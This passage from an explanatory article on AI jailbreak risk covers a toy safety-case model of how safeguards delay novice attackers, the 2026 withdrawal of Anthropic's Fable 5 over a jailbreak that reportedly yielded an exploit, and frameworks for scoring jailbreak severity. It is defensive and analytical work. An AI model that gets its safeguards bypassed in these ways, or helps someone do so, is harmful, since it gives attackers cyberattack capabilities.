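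The next step is to estimate how the extra time affects a novice's chances. Let p_pre(t) be the probability that a project succeeds after t days with the unrestricted model, and p_post(t) the probability with safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests per day when nothing blocks him, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice with r answers is thus equally likely to succeed in both cases, but with safeguards he reaches that point E(r) days later. The expected harm per year is

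R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the probability of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The company calculates R for a world with the protected model and for a world without the model. The difference is the harm the model adds, and the company releases the model only if this is below a threshold.

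For a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 novices make an attempt, and that each one who persists long enough has a 10% chance of success:

| | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 60 | 400 | 40 |
| Model with safeguards | 120 | 100 | 10 |
| No model | 180 | 20 | 2 |

The unrestricted model adds 38 successes, and the protected one adds 8. If jailbreaking took 120 days or more, the model would save novices no time and add no successes.

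This way of calculating risk makes some apparent progress look less important. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took more than 7 hours to find their jailbreak. If it worked on every request and nobody patched it, finding it would add only about a day to a 60-day project, which would deter almost nobody. A novice would probably take much longer to find it. But the safety case can't include that extra time, because it deliberately uses red-teamers who are more competent than novices to avoid underestimating the risk. Safeguards add months only if the attacker has to keep repeating the work, for example by finding a new jailbreak after each patch and opening a new account after each ban.

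### The assumptions that matter most

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but say a company can adjust all of them to err on the side of overstating the risk. They also warn that overstating it too much will cause false alarms and burden the company unnecessarily.

The argument depends on the claim that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices along the chosen route. The calculation leaves out well-funded groups and novices who find another route. The company has to rule out serious added risk from both separately, and in the example it does so with experts' judgments of what the model can do.

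The estimate also depends heavily on how long people persist, which the company learns by surveying experts. In the example above, if 200 novices instead of 100 were willing to spend 120 days, the protected model would add 18 successes instead of 8, even though it would be no easier to jailbreak.

Another assumption is that a novice makes the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards. A real novice might get the easier parts from a textbook or a less protected chatbot, and jailbreak the stronger model only for the rest. The safeguards would then delay the novice less than the red-teamers' curves suggest.

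The harm must also develop slowly enough for the company to react. In the example, the company has a month to repair a failing defense or restrict access. In a simulation with illustrative settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a response within a month was fast enough. But the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak wouldn't encourage more people to try. Clymer and colleagues concede that a company probably couldn't respond in time to threats that develop much faster, and they leave that problem open. They also say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do great harm, as may be true of some cyberattacks.

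### A model withdrawn over one jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to a leading model because of a jailbreak that its developer considered minor. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model, on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials two days later about its report of jailbreaking the model. At least five other companies also called. An official said the administration spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat.

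At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received the export control order that led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The order applied even to the company's foreign employees.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sources told Axios that it gave access to abilities that threatened national security. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work on software flaws. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that in one case the model also provided an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic did not mention an exploit in its first statement, and in July it included exploit development among the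 activities it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block. The company maintained that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. They accused it of releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up a clearinghouse to review such models. A source close to the company said Anthropic had given notice several times and nobody had objected. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An official said any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, a requirement one person described as "a de-facto licensing regime".

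Some officials may have wanted a guarantee against jailbreaks. WIRED's *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) reported that the White House had told Anthropic to make Fable impossible to jailbreak before it would approve the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) had already mentioned this option and noted that perfect resistance might be impossible. It also reported that the Commerce Department would meet three of Anthropic's technical staff. One of them was Nicholas Carlini, whose attacks had defeated many defenses for image classifiers.

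On the day of the order, Anthropic said it doubted that any company could currently prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but the first point has independent support. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Anthropic said no tester, including the Institute, had yet found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but that someone probably would eventually.

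The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* describes an open letter in which more than 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely so. They also argued that the order deprived defenders of the best tools while Chinese open models were only months behind. The Decoder itself argued that the important questions are how severe a breach is and how quickly countermeasures work.

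By July, Fable 5 was available worldwide again, with the new classifier against Amazon's technique. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on the classifier, and that in the few cases the classifier doesn't block, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ran tests. If officials did demand a model that nobody could jailbreak, they accepted one that didn't meet that standard.

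Anthropic considered the bypass minor because it gave an attacker little. It would look alarming if judged by effort alone, because Moussouris says it took only questions that defenders normally ask.

### Rating a jailbreak by more than its cost

The question is hard partly because people use the word jailbreak for very different things. When an AI researcher publicly claimed a separate jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals. It said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a standard measure of severity, like the CVSS scale that security teams use to score software flaws, because nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

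In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of such a measure, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Business Standard's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it can't rate one that helps with a biological weapon. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

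| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing models and tools can do | Makes the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to steer it | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
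| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending on queries, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The framework scores a jailbreak's severity by capability gain and scope, and its likelihood by ease of deployment and discovery, then adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a minimum and maximum rating, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools can't rate highly, however easy it is to find and deploy. A jailbreak that scores 0 may still be harmful, but the developer can deal with it through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

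The framework would probably not have settled the dispute over Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique added nothing to what other models could do, which would mean a capability gain of 0. The officials' claim that it gave access to dangerous abilities of Mythos implies a much higher score. But the framework would have focused the argument on whether other models could produce the same results, which both sides could test.

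The framework compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak can score lower later. Anthropic's draft scale works the same way. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had gotten a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Today the same result would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

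Because this baseline moves, a jailbreak's score can fall even though nobody is safer. If one company releases a very capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any other model gives attackers less that they couldn't get elsewhere, so it scores lower. The likelihood scores also reflect the risk from ordinary criminals better than the risk from capable groups. A jailbreak that is very expensive to find scores 0 for ease of discovery, but a well-funded group might easily afford to find it and do more harm with it than a novice could.

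Anthropic's scale leaves more room for judgment in such cases. Staff can never lower a rating, but they can raise it, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals one critical flaw in widely used software, or when several jailbreaks are much more dangerous in combination. Tom's Hardware found the Forum's later draft strikingly similar to Anthropic's but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum invited comments on its framework until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

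Nobody can rate a jailbreak unless its finder reports it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers must give outside researchers effective ways to report what they find.

A severity rating also describes a single jailbreak, while governments and customers have to judge whole systems. FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards for that purpose in July 2026, alongside its leaderboard. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the standard defines attacks that any frontier model should withstand, using publicly documented techniques that other leading developers already defend against. FAR.AI says that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. But if the companies with the weakest safeguards adopted it, it would raise the cost of the cheapest jailbreaks, which attackers can use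 when a better-protected model refuses them.
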